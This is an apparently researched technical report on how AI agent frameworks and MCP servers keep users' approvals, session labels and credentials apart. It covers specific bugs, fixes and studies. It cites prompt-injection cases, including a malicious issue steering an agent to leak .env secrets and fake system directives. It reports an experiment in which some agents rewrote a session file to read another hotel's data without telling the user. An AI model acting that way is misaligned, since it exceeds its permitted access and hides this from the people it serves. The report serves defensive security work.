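The dispute was about how to handle approvals when there is no identity. The first version had a strict mode that refused them. An automated reviewer objected that approvals no longer worked by default for a developer testing an agent on a laptop, where no cloud platform supplies an identity. The pull request's description had promised that default local use would not change. The tests had not caught the problem because they always supplied a fake identity.

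On the same day, eavanvalkenburg removed the strict requirement and added a test that saves and redeems an approval without an identity. In the revised version, an approval without an identity gets an empty key, and an answer without an identity matches it. That works well on a laptop, but on a shared server whose identity lookup has failed, every user has the same empty key, so the check passes for all of them.

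eavanvalkenburg added the change to the merge queue on 18 June, but GitHub removed it because it conflicted with the main branch, and it was still open the next day. It is unclear whether Microsoft merged it later. By November, in any case, the package had a stricter design. According to Microsoft's *agent-framework-foundry-hosting 1.0.0b261112* (2026), hosted requests must come with a user identifier from the platform, and the default store keeps approvals separate for each user and each sandbox, the isolated environment in which a hosted session runs. Local use still needs no identity. Nobody can resume an approval from the old, unscoped store, and Microsoft warns that looking up old data by user alone would not be safe.

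The AG-UI package settles the same dispute by requiring the developer to choose. Since version 1.23.0 of the framework, from 22 October, a developer who registers an endpoint must either supply a function that returns the caller's authorization scope or declare `single_user=True`. A missing scope causes an error. This seems better than the empty key, because local use needs only one extra argument and a forgotten setting can't put all users in one scope without warning. A developer can still choose too broad a scope. One of Microsoft's examples returns the same scope for everyone who has the API key, so two people who share the key can both access that scope's approvals.

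### The fixes of October and November 2026

Microsoft changed its approval code in most of the framework's releases that autumn. Releasebot's copies of the release notes usually describe each change in one line and contain no reports of anyone exploiting the faults. Python version 1.20.0, from 2 October, required a session for local approvals and refused calls when it could not determine what an approval belonged to.

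Version 1.22.0, from 15 October, stopped clients from overwriting approval records. AG-UI has a "Shared State" that the web page and the server can both change, and the framework copies it into the session's state for the agent to use. The session's state also held the approval records, so a client could replace one by sending a value under the same name. A stored snapshot of the conversation could replace them too, and an old one might bring back an approval that somebody had since refused. The framework now reserves the names of these records and gives the server's values precedence.

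The same release bound workflow interrupts to a thread, AG-UI's term for a conversation. The server has to check the thread as well as the user, because Alice may have two conversations open. One might contain a stranger's bug report and the other only her own notes, and her "yes" in the second should not release a call in the first. The server still has to check the user because, as Microsoft warns, a thread identifier is not a credential.

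In .NET, version 1.25.0 (14 October) began automatically rejecting approval requests that never receive a response. Version 1.26.0 (23 October) rejected duplicate request identifiers. Rejecting a duplicate is safer than overwriting the earlier call, but in a store that all users share, Bob's request could block a request from Alice with the same identifier, so the store still needs to keep sessions separate.

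Another .NET change, made in version 1.23.0, was to delete the stored approval only if the run succeeds. If the software deleted the approval first and the connection then failed, Alice would have to answer again. But if the tool posts the comment just before the run fails, a second attempt with the same approval could post it twice. Foundry Hosting's documentation warns that a tool is not guaranteed to act exactly once, and advises developers to make repeated calls harmless.

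Python version 1.26.0, released on 13 November, combined several of these protections for FIDES. It binds an approval to the stored call in its standard form and to a snapshot of the pending session. The response to an approval request can therefore no longer supply its own version of the call. Responses could do so before, which led to the metadata finding in the FIDES review six months earlier.

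### Standing grants

Once Alice has chosen "always approve" for `post_comment`, later calls need no identifier, prompt or answer. This standing grant removes most of the steps at which a server could detect a mistake. Whether it also approves another user's calls depends on where the software looks for the grant and how much the grant covers.

In an Agent Framework workflow, an AgentExecutor runs an agent as one step. Between runs, it keeps one session, which holds the conversation history, pending approvals and "always approve" rules. If all users share the workflow, Bob's comment can go out without his approval because of Alice's rule. Version 1.25.0, from 7 November, binds each executor and its session to the first authorization scope that runs it. A request from any other scope gets an error before it reaches the model.

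This protection covers only objects in memory. If a developer's code loads one saved session into two new objects, one for Alice and one for Bob, the framework treats them as unrelated, although both contain Alice's rule. Microsoft advises developers to start every such session with fresh state. Mastra, another agent framework, also keeps permission policies and pending approvals in its session object, which is sensible as long as each request reaches the right session.

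A grant for a session should also end with the session. If sessions shared a default identifier such as "web-session", Alice's grant would remain in force for the next user.

Some approvals cover more than the user was shown. In the framework's integration with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, an application could answer a request to open a web address with "approve for session" without naming a domain. The software then applied the approval to the whole host. A user who approved one page on a code-hosting site would also have approved every other page there, including pages written by strangers. Since version 1.25.0, an answer that doesn't name a domain covers only one use, and an application must name the domain to get permission for the whole session.

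Two agents can also share grants. Alice's assistant might use an agent that publishes software releases as a tool, and both agents might have a tool called `write_file`. If they share approval state, her permission for the assistant's tool could also cover the other agent's. Version 1.26.0 keeps a run's approval state separate when one agent serves as another's tool.

### What an approval must be bound to

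The policy can change while a call waits for approval. Rerunning the policy check before the tool starts is not enough when the approval was itself an exception to the policy. Suppose FIDES stops a file write because Alice's session has read an untrusted issue, and she allows it anyway. If the developer then bans all writes to that folder, her approval should not override the new rule, which she never saw. Version 1.25.0 refuses FIDES calls if the tool policy is invalid or the authority behind the call has changed. To cover the remaining cases, a server can store the policy version and the reason for the block with each approval, and ask again if either has changed.

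| Bind the approval to | What the server checks | Fault this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The authenticated person who answers has the right to approve this call | Bob answers for Alice, or one person counts as two approvers |
| Session | The answer belongs to the conversation in which the call stopped | Alice's "yes" in one conversation releases a call in another |
| Exact call | The identifier, tool, server connection and output destination match the stored call, and nobody has used the approval yet | A duplicate identifier releases Bob's call, or a repeated answer runs the same call twice |
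| Arguments | The arguments are the ones the person saw or deliberately edited | Consent to one comment posts a different one |
| Policy version | The rules and the reason for the block are the same as when the person answered | An old "yes" overrides a rule that the developer added later |
| Expiry | Somebody answered, and the deadline has not passed | A forgotten prompt releases an outdated call, or silence counts as consent |

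## What identifies a session when the model provider keeps the conversation?

Software can tie an approval or a label to a session only if it can tell which session a request belongs to. This is simple when the agent stores the whole conversation itself. With service-side history, the provider stores the text, the application stores the labels, and only an identifier connects them. One conversation can have several identifiers, and some change during the conversation.

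### The identifiers of one conversation

The Python session object in Microsoft's Agent Framework holds a local identifier, `session_id`, and the provider's identifier, `service_session_id`. According to Mintlify's *Sessions API Reference*, the framework generates a random `session_id` if the developer supplies none, while `service_session_id` can start empty and change later.

The second field's value depends on the provider. OpenAI offers two ways to continue a stored conversation. The application can create a conversation object, whose identifier stays the same across devices and jobs. Or it can chain responses, where each response has its own identifier and the next request passes the latest one as `previous_response_id`. Agent Framework chains responses by default when it uses OpenAI's Responses interface (Microsoft, 2026).

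Tool servers can add more identifiers. Until July 2026, a remote MCP server could issue an `Mcp-Session-Id` when a client connected, and the client had to send it with every later request. There was no agreement on what a session covered. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session from launch to exit. A server that stored labels under this identifier would have lost them after each call from ChatGPT and mixed the labels of all the conversations in such a desktop program.

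Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of these sessions. A tool that has to keep state between calls now returns a *handle*, such as a `basket_id` for a shopping cart, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

| Identifier | Who issues it | When it first exists | Does it change during the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `session_id` | The application or the framework | When the application creates the session object | Only if the application creates a new object without restoring it |
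| Conversation identifier | The provider | When the application creates the conversation, which can be before the first message | No |
| Response identifier | The provider | When the model first responds | Yes, with every response |
| `Mcp-Session-Id` (until July 2026) | The tool server | When the client connects | Yes, whenever the client opens a new session |
| Tool handle | The tool server | When a tool creates the object | No, but one conversation can have several |

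None of these identifiers is reliably secret. OpenAI's dashboard displays stored responses, and Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copy-paste buffers and the prompts of other agents. The provider is also unlikely to detect a mix-up between users, because it usually identifies the caller only by the application's API key, which is the same for every user. If the application sends Alice's response identifier with Bob's message, the provider continues Alice's conversation.

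### Three turns under the wrong identifier

Suppose a developer stores context labels in a dictionary keyed by `service_session_id`, because the provider holds the conversation. The application chains responses, and the software reads the identifier once, at the start of each run. If it finds no label for that identifier, it starts with a new one marked trusted and public.

| Turn | Alice's session | Key | Label the software starts with | Correct label at the start |
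|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the malicious issue | (empty) | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| 2 | Reads `.env` | `resp_1` | trusted, public | untrusted, public |
| 3 | Tries to post the contents of `.env` | `resp_2` | trusted, public | untrusted, private |

On the first turn, the model has not answered yet, so the key is empty. The software saves Alice's label, "untrusted, public", under the empty key. When Bob starts his first conversation, his key is empty too, so he gets Alice's label and cannot write files. Every new user shares this entry, and a label never becomes less restrictive, so after a busy morning almost everyone's first message will start as untrusted and private.

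On turn two, the key is `resp_1`. The software finds nothing saved under it, so the label is clean, even though the provider still gives the model the malicious issue. The assistant then reads `.env`, and the software saves "private" under `resp_1`. On turn three, the key is `resp_2`, so the label is clean again and the assistant can post the passwords in public.

This is session identity drift. It needs no overlapping runs, so a lock would not help. A test with one user and one message would miss it, because within a single run the label works correctly. (If the software looked up the identifier before every tool call instead, the label could disappear even within a run, because each call to the model returns a new response identifier.)

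Creating a conversation object before the first message would solve both problems. So would using `session_id`, if the application saves it. Microsoft documents how to build a session from an existing provider identifier. If a web server built a session this way for every request without restoring the old `session_id`, it would get a new random one each time, and the labels would again stop matching the conversation.

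A sounder approach keeps the label inside the session and moves the whole session whenever its key changes, as the sample code in Microsoft's *Introducing agent and workflow channels* (2026) does. The code creates a new response identifier before the run, loads the session under the old one, and saves it under the new one afterwards. On the first turn, when the request contains no identifier, the code uses the new one to load the session too, so new users do not share an empty key. But the old identifier comes from the request body, and Microsoft leaves the application to check that the caller may use it.

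### Branches, new providers and restarts

Chained responses can form a tree. A new request can continue from any earlier response, which Microsoft recommends for features such as "undo" and "try again". Suppose Alice asks a harmless question, then has the agent read the malicious issue, then returns to the first answer and asks something else. The issue is not part of the new branch, so the branch should start out trusted. The correct label λ of a response *r* combines everything on the path that leads to it:

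λ(*r*) = λ(parent(*r*)) ⊔ ℓ(*r*)

Here ℓ(*r*) is the combined label of everything that turn added, and the path starts with the label trusted and public. Keeping one label for the whole session would be safe but too strict, because the label would not fall when Alice went back. Restoring the earlier label while the next request still continues from the later response is dangerous, because the history then contains the issue without its label.

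Going back in the conversation does not undo what the tools did. On Foundry, a separate `agent_session_id` identifies the sandbox where an agent keeps its files. If the agent copied the issue into a file, it can still read that file from a branch that starts before the copy, as long as the sandbox is the same, so the file needs its own label. Saved labels can also be lost while the conversation continues. According to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions*, a request that gives only a previous response identifier runs in a new sandbox, where labels that the agent had saved as a file in the old one would be missing.

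A change of provider can make the empty key permanent. Microsoft presents switching providers without changing application code as an advantage. But Anthropic's Claude and the local model server Ollama do not store conversations, and neither does OpenAI's Responses interface with `store=false`. With these, no turn has a provider identifier, so a dictionary keyed by that identifier, which already worked badly, would now permanently give all users the same label. Microsoft warns that reusing a session with another provider "can lead to invalid context". If the application copies the old messages to the new provider, it must copy their labels too.

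After a restart on another server, the application can restore a session from a saved dictionary that contains both identifiers and the session's state, but not a label that the first server kept only in memory. Labels can also be deleted too early. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit for conversation objects, so a clean-up job that deletes labels after 30 days would leave older conversations usable and unlabelled.

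OpenAI's advice for a lost identifier has a similar risk. If the service cannot find a previous response during a WebSocket connection (one that stays open between requests), OpenAI advises the application to resend the full conversation and leave `previous_response_id` empty. This restores all the untrusted text but not a label stored under the old identifier.

MCP's new design handles restarts by having the client hold the state. In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" with an encoded `requestState`. The client returns this value with the answer, so any server can finish the job. The value is only base64, which anyone can decode, and it contains a step number and the names of the three files. If someone changed the names, a server that accepted the value without a signature or a fresh check could delete the wrong files.

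### Decision record 0026

Microsoft faced the question of ownership in May 2026, when it wanted agents on Foundry to keep separate memories for each user. The platform already attached a user key and a chat key to every request, but the .NET hosting package did not pass them on to the components that load memories. *Hosted session identity context for Foundry Hosting* (2026), the framework's decision record 0026, explains the design Microsoft chose and the ones it rejected.

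Microsoft chose the platform's own two keys because the source of the identity mattered most for security. It rejected the `user` field in the Responses format because the caller fills it in and could enter anyone's name. It also rejected a custom header, `x-client-user`, as a non-standard duplicate of what the platform supplied.

It then had to decide where to keep them:

- A special session type that wraps the ordinary one would have required changes throughout the framework, because the standard chat agent accepts only its own session class.
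- A new property on the basic session class would have put the idea of a hosted user into agents that have none.
- `AsyncLocal`, which resembles Python's context variables, would have required every component to contain its own code for reading the identity, and nothing would have made the identity read-only.
- Microsoft chose to store the identity in the session's general state. Any component can read it, but only the hosting package has the method for setting it.

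When a request arrives, the hosting package first obtains both keys and returns a server error if either is missing. If the session has no identity yet, the package stores these keys as its identity. If it already has one, both stored keys must exactly match those just obtained. If either differs, the package returns error 403 ("forbidden") with a short message that does not reveal which key was wrong.

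The comparison catches a component that overwrites the stamp, because the owner's next request will no longer match. It would not catch Bob if he could edit the stored session and replace Alice's keys with his own. A cryptographic signature on the stamp could catch that, but Microsoft decided against one because the platform sets the live keys on every request. That is a good reason to trust the live keys, though not the stored ones. Still, anyone who can edit stored sessions probably has easier ways to do harm.

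Microsoft acknowledges a larger gap. An application can create a conversation before the agent receives its first request, and until then the session has no owner. An attacker who plants an unstamped session under Alice's conversation identifier and makes the first request becomes its owner, and Alice then gets the 403. Microsoft argues that this is no worse than having no check, and that the attack is difficult in practice because the platform assigns the identifiers. Recording the owner when the application creates the conversation would close the gap. Microsoft later adopted a stricter rule for approvals and refuses to resume old ones that have no owner.

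### Tying labels to the provider's history

If the software applies the label from one of Alice's conversations to another of her conversations, even a perfect owner check will not detect the mismatch between label and text, because Alice owns both.

According to Releasebot, Python version 1.26.0 of Agent Framework, from November 2026, binds FIDES policy state to the "effective service-history continuation", the point in the provider's record from which the next request continues. The local record must also cover that history exactly. FIDES rejects continuations that are "opaque, changed, malformed, or partially archived" before it runs an approved call or contacts the model. A related change makes FIDES fail closed when provider-owned history is unavailable.

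The release notes do not define these terms. "Opaque" probably means that the framework has an identifier for the conversation but no record of its text, as when another program started it. A "changed" continuation might be one where the saved labels belong to `resp_2` but the request continues from `resp_5`. "Partially archived" suggests that the framework can match only some of the messages. In the three-turn example, a check like this would have stopped turn two with an error instead of giving it a clean label.

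The drawback is that some conversations can no longer continue. An application that opens an existing provider conversation, as Microsoft's documentation allows, may now get an error if FIDES has no record of that conversation's contents. Conversations from before the upgrade are probably affected too. It is less clear what happens when the provider shortens a long history by itself. Microsoft says developers cannot control what the provider summarises or drops. If FIDES treats this as a change, it will reject the longest conversations, which users are likely to miss most.

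FIDES could instead have resumed such conversations with the most restrictive label. Alice could then read her old chat and ask questions about it, but tools that send or change things would need approval. That would be enough if the conversation were certainly hers and only the labels were missing. But if the identifier might lead to Bob's conversation, the model's first reply could reveal his messages, because FIDES does not check replies. So it seems right to refuse to resume when the owner is in doubt, and to restrict the session when only the labels are missing. FIDES refuses in both cases, which loses more conversations than necessary but leaves less room for error.

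### Amazon's policy sessions

AWS offers a different kind of binding in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between agents and their tools and can apply rules that depend on earlier events, such as barring an agent from calling outside services once it has read patient data. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* defines a *policy session* as the group of requests over which the gateway evaluates these rules.

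The application generates the session's identifier, preferably at random, and sends it with every request. The gateway combines the identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so if Alice and Bob send the same identifier, they get separate histories. Foundry also lets callers choose a session identifier, but Microsoft's *Create a session* requires it to be unique within the agent's endpoint. If Bob picks one that Alice already uses, the platform presumably has to reject it, so Bob learns that it is in use. AWS's design avoids this small breach of noninterference.

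AWS also handles the empty identifier safely. Without an identifier, the gateway creates no session, and the request fails if any rule depends on history, so new users cannot end up sharing one entry. On a gateway without authentication, however, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history, and AWS calls the rules "advisory only".

Binding a session to its caller keeps users apart, but a caller can still start a new session with an empty history. AWS warns that using a new session identifier for every request effectively disables the rules. An application would do this if it sent the latest response identifier, which changes with each response, as the session identifier.

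The gateway's history can also expire before the conversation does. A policy session ends after 24 hours without activity, while an OpenAI conversation has no fixed time limit. Suppose Alice's agent reads a patient's record on Monday, and she next uses the chat on Wednesday. The record is still in the model's context, but the gateway's new history does not include the read, so the gateway would allow a call to an outside service. AWS recommends one identifier per conversation, but the gateway cannot check that the application follows this advice. A system with service-side history needs both a policy history tied to the caller, as in the gateway, and labels tied to the text, as in FIDES.

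When a request passes from the gateway to an agent and back for a tool call, AWS carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity in a signed token that lasts 15 minutes. Because the agent's code cannot alter the token, a malicious document cannot trick the agent into switching to a new session partway through a request.

### Why an identifier does not prove a right

The software uses an identifier to find the record it needs. The identifier has to pass through browsers, providers and tool servers, and anyone who sees it along the way can send it in their own request. The server therefore has to base a caller's right to the record on something the caller cannot simply copy into a request, such as a verified login.

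An attacker can also exploit a tool handle through an innocent user's session. The model writes the handle into its tool calls, so a malicious document in Bob's session could contain Alice's `basket_id` and cause the model to use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the unauthorised use of a handle "state handle hijacking" and forbids servers with authorization from accepting possession of a handle as authentication. It suggests storing state under the key `<user_id>:<handle>` and taking the user's identifier from a verified token.

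As with approval keys, joining the parts with a colon is unsafe if user identifiers can contain colons, so storing them in two database columns is better.

A server without logins can identify a session only by its handle. For that case, Alexander recommends a handle with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime, because anyone who obtains it has access until it expires.

Microsoft describes Foundry's isolation key as "a partitioning value, not an authentication or authorization mechanism", so the key may not prove who the caller is. By default, the platform derives the key from the caller's login token. In its other mode, it accepts whatever the application puts in a header without validating it. If a web application copied that header from the browser, Bob could enter Alice's key and see her sessions. The application therefore has to set the header from its own record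 of who is logged in.

That record can be wrong too. Microsoft's hosting channels let a user start a conversation in a web client and continue it on Telegram if the application maps both accounts to one session. If the application links Bob's Telegram account to Alice by mistake, every later check will compare Alice's identity with itself and succeed.

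## How do shared tool connections and credentials mix users up?

A server that has matched a request to the right user usually still has to contact another system to carry it out. Its connection to that system may hold a separate record of who is asking. If Alice's and Bob's requests share that connection, a tool can act for the wrong person or send its answer to the wrong one.

### What a tool connection remembers

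MCP has become the common standard for these connections. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month for MCP's software kits. An MCP client inside the agent's harness connects to an MCP server, which offers a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a *schema*, a description of the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments, and the server returns the result. Each request has a number, which the server repeats in its reply so the client can match the two.

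Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake to exchange protocol versions and capabilities. The server could then open a session and remember things between calls. Login works separately. According to Descope, which sells login software, MCP has relied since June 2025 on an authorization server that issues access tokens, and the MCP server checks the token in each request.

| What a connection may hold | What can happen if Alice and Bob share it |
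|---|---|
| Access token and other headers | Bob's call runs with Alice's permissions |
| Server-side session | Alice selects a project, and Bob's next call changes it |
| Requests awaiting replies | Bob receives the answer to Alice's request |
| Saved list of tools | Bob's agent sees tools that only Alice may use |

The July revision addresses the last of these by requiring servers to mark each tool list as public or private. Model Context Protocol explains that this mark controls whether a cache shared by several users may store the list.

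### Two requests with the same number

The official MCP software kit for the programming language TypeScript had a fault that sent messages to the wrong client. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory from 4 February, describes two ways this could happen.

One mix-up involves the *transport*, the object that passes messages between a server and its clients. It records which connection is waiting for which request number, but each client numbers its own requests from 0, so two clients soon use the same numbers.

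| Step | What happens | Connection recorded for request 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's agent sends request 4, to read her notes | Alice's |
| 2 | Bob's agent sends request 4, to read a public issue | Bob's |
| 3 | The server finishes reading Alice's notes and looks up request 4 | Bob's |
| 4 | The server sends Alice's notes to Bob's agent | Bob's |

Bob's agent is waiting for a reply numbered 4, so it accepts this one. If his agent uses a label system such as FIDES, the system will label the notes as output from the tool that Bob called. It will then treat Alice's private notes as a public issue, and Bob's agent may post them. Alice's agent never receives its reply and keeps waiting.

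The other fault involves the server object, which stored its current transport in a single field and overwrote it each time a developer connected a new one. This is the same mistake as keeping `current_user` in a shared agent. The final reply to a request already in progress still reached the right client, but progress messages and questions to the user went through the shared field. If Alice's call led the server to ask "Delete 3 files?", the question could appear on Bob's screen, but only if his connection was using the same request number. Otherwise, the software raised an error. Messages outside any request always went to whoever had connected last.

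OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the severity of the faults at 7.1 out of 10. They affect versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and occur only when several clients connect at once. They were most common in "stateless" servers, which keep no session between requests. A developer can easily assume that such a server has nothing to mix up, and so reuse its objects.

Version 1.26.0 raises an error if a developer connects a server object that already has a transport, or gives a stateless transport a second request, but it does not make sharing these objects safe. GitHub advises developers to create a new server object and transport for each request, or for each session if the server uses sessions. The advisory's sample code for sessions finds a session's objects by the `Mcp-Session-Id` header alone, so a real service would also have to check that the caller owns the session.

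### A valid token for the wrong person

A reply can reach the right client and still contain another user's data. Suppose the agent object holds one MCP client whose headers apply to every call. While Alice's run waits for the handshake, Bob's run can overwrite her token, just as it could overwrite `current_user`. Alice's call then goes out with Bob's token, the tool server accepts the token as valid, and Bob's files appear in her conversation.

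A simpler version doesn't depend on unlucky timing. The agent connects with the first user's token and keeps the connection open. Every later user then acts as the first user until the token expires or the server restarts.

MCP's token rules do not prevent this. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to specify which server they want a token for, and servers to check that a token was meant for them. Clients must also store credentials separately for each authorization server that issued them. These rules stop a token for the file server from working on the email server. But Alice's and Bob's tokens are both meant for the file server, so either passes the check.

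### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to another customer's users. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. The server was offline from 5 to 17 June, according to status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

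The estimate may include everyone who could have been affected. UpGuard (2025) reports that on 16 June Asana notified every customer whose users had used the server. It also reports that there was no sign of an attack and no evidence that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana asked customers to check the data they had recently retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It also made them reconnect manually when the server returned.

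It remains unclear which kind of sharing was to blame. Jessica Lyons of The Register found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, and Asana offered its later post-mortem only on request. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure was limited to "each user's access scope". If that means only data the affected user could open was at risk, the cause could have been a misdirected reply, a mixed-up token, or a cache that stored answers without the customer's name. The incident is still good evidence that an MCP server can mix up customers for a month before anyone notices.

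### A fresh session for every call

MCP's July revision removed sessions and the handshake, so each request now contains everything the server needs to interpret it. It also removed `tasks/list`, which listed all of a client's long-running jobs, because, according to Model Context Protocol, it "can't be scoped safely without sessions". Akamai says the revision ended the hijacking of protocol sessions, but warns that developers now have to build the boundaries between users themselves.

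Client software can still share connections, and older servers still use sessions. In Agent Framework's declarative workflows, the component that calls MCP tools used to keep sessions open and reuse them, so one workflow could pick up state left by another. Two November 2026 releases, Python version 1.25.0 and .NET version 1.28.0, ended this. The component now opens a new session for every call and closes it afterwards, according to Releasebot. In Python, even a request for the list of tools gets its own session. Developers can still set the old cache size, but the setting now only produces a warning.

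However, a tool server can then no longer use its session to remember earlier calls. Suppose Alice's assistant fills a shopping basket that the server keeps in the session, then asks her to approve the order. The approved call could previously resume the same session, but now it starts a new one with an empty basket. The same happens when a workflow resumes from a checkpoint. Microsoft recommends giving the basket an explicit handle and saving the handle with the workflow. Developers can instead write their own component that keeps sessions open, but then they have to keep users separate themselves.

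This seems a small loss for approvals that take days. As Descope notes, a restart or a dropped connection could already lose the old session identifier and force the client to start over. The loss matters more for short waits and for tools that need several calls in a row, such as one that controls a web browser.

A new session can reuse an existing network connection. The .NET version creates a separate MCP client for each call but lets the application reuse the underlying network connections. For ordinary web requests from workflows, the same release requires developers to turn off cookies, which websites use to recognise returning visitors. If users shared a cookie store, a site could mistake Bob for Alice because she had logged in first.

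Other MCP tools in the Python framework keep their connections open, so version 1.25.0 attaches headers to each outgoing request instead of to the connection. The framework lets calls with the same headers overlap but isolates calls that change the identity. This keeps Bob's token off Alice's calls, but it does not separate state stored on the tool server. If Alice and Bob still share a server-side session, her call can have the right token and still go to the project that Bob selected. Microsoft therefore leaves it to applications to order such calls correctly.

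### When the model chooses the customer

Correct headers don't prevent mix-ups if the model selects whose data to request. Many services keep several customers' records in one database, and their tools take the customer as an argument, as in `get_reservations(hotel_id)`. The service checks that the user may see that hotel, then returns its bookings.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that this check suits ordinary programs but not agents. An ordinary program's code determines which hotel it requests. An agent's choice comes from a model, and anyone who can put text in front of the model can influence it. They call such an agent a *stochastic deputy*, after the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority it holds for someone else. If E(*p*) is the set of tenants that principal *p* may access, one successful attack can reach:

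Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in E(*p*)

This is every record of every tenant in the set, even if the user's task concerned only one tenant. A receptionist at a single hotel could expose little, but a manager of 30 hotels could expose the records of all 30. The danger is greatest when an agent uses one service account for all its users, because E(*p*) then contains every customer and the check excludes nobody.

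To test this, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user could access three hotels and was working in one of them. The tool came in three versions. The first had a hotel argument and a correct check. The second had no hotel argument, and the session determined the hotel. The third had the hotel argument plus an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

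In one test, the user asked for another hotel's figures for a comparison. With the argument and no extra instruction, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the service allowed all 26. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which always declined.

Whether these 26 reads were leaks is debatable, because the user was entitled to see both hotels and made the request in their own message. Baig and colleagues deliberately chose an ordinary request because neither a model nor a filter can tell a legitimate comparison from an illegitimate one. A clearer test hid the instruction in a guest's note, which the user had not written. That attack succeeded in nine of 66 trials with the same tool, all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fake system directive in the user's message succeeded in 37 of 66. Neither attack ever succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-5.6 models,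 but the older GPT-5.4 mini followed the fake directive in all 18 of its trials.

Without the hotel argument, the tool never accepted a request for another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent still got the other hotel's data. These agents had access to a command line, and the test kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT-5.4 mini agent replaced the hotel in that file or wrote a new file, then called the tool again, and none of them told the user.

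Some agents used a neighbouring trial's session file, so the log recorded their reads under that trial. One Claude trial at first appeared to have leaked data that another agent had taken. An ordinary service's log could mislead investigators in the same way. If Alice's call goes out with Bob's token, the log will show that Bob opened his own file.

The instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data also worked, with no leaks in 33 trials of the comparison request. But Baig and colleagues tested it only with Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, and 33 trials cannot rule out a leak rate of up to about 10%.

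Baig and colleagues' remedy therefore requires developers both to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments and to have the server take it from a signed token that the agent cannot forge. The live system rejected all seven kinds of altered or missing token they tried, but they did not test whether it accepted a valid one.

This remedy differs from what the experiment tested. The signed token lists every tenant the user may access, and the formal security goal only requires reads to stay within that list. The conventional tool met that goal in all 26 disputed cases. The second version of the tool did better because its session covered just one hotel. Removing the argument will therefore protect Alice's other hotels only if her credential is also limited to the one she is working in. The design also allows a separate tool for choosing among permitted tenants, which would let the model choose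 the tenant again.

Baig and colleagues also avoid reusing database connections, because a reused connection could still hold the previous user's list of tenants, and the next query would then read the wrong data without any error. Opening a new connection took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They measured this over a private network link, so a server next to its database would probably connect much faster. They now suggest reusing connections and resetting the list each time, but have not built this.

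The study covers one hotel management system, which belongs to the researchers' organisation, and includes only four trials for each of the two small open models. The rates for particular models will soon be out of date, but the conclusion that a service will allow any permitted tenant the model specifies does not depend on those rates.

### Checking access before the model sees the data

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, put the check in document search. Search systems rank documents by relevance, and the best match for Alice's question may belong to Bob's company. From a shared collection *D*, a search *q* by user *u* should return only:

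{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit}

Here θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and P is the access policy. Arceo and Narsing built this into OGX, an open-source agent server formerly called Llama Stack. The server first checks whether the user may search a collection, then filters the documents by owner and by attributes such as the user's team. The server also runs the agent's tool calls, so a modified client cannot skip the check.

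Without the filter, 98–100% of test searches returned another tenant's data, and with it none did. Arceo and Narsing call the added delay "negligible". The 98–100% figure comes from searches with no access control, so it shows that ranking doesn't separate customers, not how often real services leak. Baig and colleagues used a harder baseline, a conventional tool that already checked access correctly. They also found a larger delay from filtering, with their deployed query taking a median of 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a bare tenant filter, although they attribute most of the difference to a missing database index.

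When the filter runs also affects what users can learn about each other. Some databases apply it during the search, while others find the best matches first and then remove the forbidden ones. If a search finds ten documents and eight belong to other companies, Alice gets two, even if the collection holds more of her own. No text leaks, but filtering after the search fails noninterference because her results depend on what other customers have stored.

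Arceo and Narsing exclude attacks that use timing or caches, and they assume that every document has the right owner and every token maps to the right tenant. Their filter would not have stopped the 26 disputed reads, because a manager with access to three hotels would pass it for all three. If a shared connection sends Bob's token with Alice's search, the filter will work as designed and return Bob's documents to Alice.

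## What do failures in ordinary web applications show?

Websites mixed up their users long before agents did. Asana never publicly explained the coding error in its MCP server, but GitHub, Valve, Wyze and OpenAI have each explained a similar failure of their own. In all four cases, users shared something that developers had added or kept for speed, such as a cache, a connection pool or a reused object.

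### A name in a shared field

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of common software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-488*, covers software that lets one session receive or use data from another. The standard example is a Java servlet, an object that answers web requests. The server normally creates only one such object and runs it on several threads at once. This one saves each visitor's name in a field, then prints a greeting from that field. If Jane's request saves her name after Dick's request saves his but before his greeting is printed, both visitors see "Jane, thanks for visiting!"

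This is the `current_user` mistake in an older setting. MITRE notes that the code works correctly with a single user. It advises developers to keep user data out of servlet fields, and it rates automated source code scanning as highly effective at finding some cases. The Java coding rules from SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, list several scanner checks for this mistake, but those checks look for Java web classes and would miss the same field in a Python agent's middleware.

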